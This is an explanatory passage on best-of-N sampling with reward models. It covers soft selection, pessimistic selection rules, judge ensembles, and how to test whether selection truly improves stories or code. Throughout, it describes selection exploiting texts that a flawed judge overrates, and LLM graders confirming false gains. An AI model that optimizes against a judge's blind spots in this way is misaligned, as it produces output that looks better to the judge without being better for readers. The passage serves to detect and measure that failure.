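Another option is to generate a large pool but not always return the top candidate. *Soft best-of-N* picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If three stories score 9, 8 and 6 and λ is 1, their chances are 71%, 26% and 4%. A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-N. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests on general instructions, a well-chosen λ kept the gain at its peak, while ordinary best-of-N went on to lose quality.

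Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called inference-time pessimism. It sets a cutoff based on the scores in the pool. Candidates below the cutoff are never picked, and each of the others is picked with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. If four candidates score 9, 8, 6 and 5, a mild setting gives them probabilities of 62.5%, 37.5%, 0% and 0%, while a more cautious one gives 37.5%, 31%, 19% and 12.5%. The rule also limits how much it can raise any text's probability above that of ordinary sampling, so one overrated text can't dominate a very large pool.

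In the GSM8K test, pessimism turned the weak reward model's 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, too small to distinguish from zero. With the strongest reward model, pessimism gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from ordinary best-of-N. These results use the best caution setting the team found, and a user would have to find a good setting first. If the judge's errors are only normal noise, choosing at random among the top-scoring candidates loses some quality for no benefit.

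A program can also penalize the scores of atypical candidates, on the grounds that the judge is less reliable on texts unlike those it usually sees. The penalty can depend on how low a probability the model assigns to the text or, in methods based on minimum Bayes risk, on how little the text resembles the other candidates. Halder and Pehlevan describe a related method that keeps only the frequent answers and then uses the reward to choose among them, which suits short factual answers. A strong penalty rejects original stories, as selection by agreement does, so for fiction it is safer to use the penalty only to discard broken drafts.

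Combining several judges helps if they overrate different texts. Suppose three judges give one story 9, 9 and 3 and another 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average (7.0 against 6.7), but the second has the higher minimum (6 against 3). Choosing by the minimum protects against a story that two judges overrate, but it also lets the harshest judge alone rule out a story. It doesn't protect against a fault that all three miss.

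### A test that separates the gains

A comparison of best-of-16 with a single answer mixes several effects. The following test separates them.

1. Choose prompts like those the system will receive, and keep those used to set N, the penalties or the judge's instructions out of the final test.
2. Generate the pool, let the selector choose, and also pick one candidate at random from the same pool.
3. Produce a baseline that costs as much as the whole search, including the judge's calls. It might be one answer from a more expensive model, or a draft with a revision.
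4. Have readers compare the selected text with the random pick, and separately with the baseline, without knowing which is which.
5. Score the candidates with a grader that took no part in selection, and plot both the selector's score and the grader's score against N.

Comparing the selected story with a random pick from the same candidates measures what the selector contributes. An ordinary single story can't isolate that contribution if the system asks for eight unusual premises, for example, because it differs from the selected story in both premise and selection. The equal-cost baseline tests whether the search was the best use of the money, since a selector can easily beat a random pick and still lose to one story from a better model at the same cost.

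Readers should see the two texts in random order, with similar lengths and formatting, and be able to say they have no preference. If the random pick is also the selected text, the comparison counts as a tie.

The plot doesn't require a new pool for every N. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. average over all the smaller groups that can be drawn from one large pool. In a pool of 16, the story with the highest score would win in 25% of the possible groups of four, the second highest in 20% and the third in 16%. Weighting the grader's scores by these shares gives the point for N = 4, with much less noise than a single group of four would.

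The selector's score almost inevitably rises as candidates are added, because the selector picks the text it scores highest. If the grader's score levels off at 16 candidates while the selector's keeps rising, the extra candidates only add texts that the selector overrates. Choosing the highest point of a noisy curve also tends to overstate the gain (the winner's curse), so the final test needs new prompts.

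### How many comparisons readers must make

Suppose readers truly prefer the selected text 57% of the time. To detect this against 50% with 80% power, using the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of comparisons is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.57 × 0.43))² / 0.07² ≈ 400

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. Smaller effects need far more readers:

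| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 57% | 398 |
| 53% | 2,180 |

With the judge in the first table (r = 0.3) and 16 candidates, the selected story is 0.53 standard deviations better than average. If two readers' ratings of the same stories correlate at 0.3, a realistic win rate for the selected story against a random candidate is about 58%. A test with 50 comparisons would usually fail to detect this improvement.

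The 400 comparisons must also be independent, ideally with a new prompt and a new reader each time. Ten readers judging the same 40 pairs also make 400 choices, but if the true preference varies by 20 percentage points from pair to pair, those choices are equivalent to only about 164 independent ones. Adding prompts therefore helps more than adding readers per prompt. If a quarter of the comparisons end without a preference and the analysis excludes them, the test needs about 530 pairs.

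### Why a second model may confirm a false gain

The real gain from search depends on how well the selector agrees with readers. Reading 400 pairs of stories takes a long time, and another model could grade them instead, but the gain measured this way would depend on how well the grader agrees with the selector.

Suppose the selector and the grader each correlate at 0.3 with true quality but at 0.7 with each other, because both favour long, polished texts. If all three measures are jointly normal, the best of 16 candidates scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the selector's mean. Choosing it raises the grader's score by 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24 standard deviations, but true quality by only 0.53. If the selector's correlation were zero with quality and 0.5 with the grader, the grader's score would still rise by 0.88 standard deviations, although readers would see no improvement. Testing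 on more prompts would make this false gain look more certain.

The problem is visible in code, where tests can show whether a program is correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges without reference answers choose among 16 candidate programs per problem. Several judges rated the selected programs as much more successful than the unit tests showed. On the same programs and tests, changing one word in the instructions from "strict" to "lenient" shifted Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many.

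Stroebl and colleagues avoided a similar problem by grading programs with more thorough tests than the selector had used. If they had used the same tests for both, wrong programs that passed would have counted as successes.

A grader may not be independent of the selector even when the two are different models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one of the two selectors, gpt-oss-20b, came from the same family as the grader, gpt-oss-120b. Models from different companies can also share a bias, such as one toward machine-written prose.

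The remedy is to give the grader some of the same pairs that people read. If the grader prefers the selected story 75% of the time and readers prefer it 57% of the time, the readers' figure is the estimate of the gain. The grader may still be useful for comparing small changes to the system if its preferences change in the same direction as the readers'. Pairs on which the grader and readers disagree are worth reading closely because they often contain the features that both models overrate.
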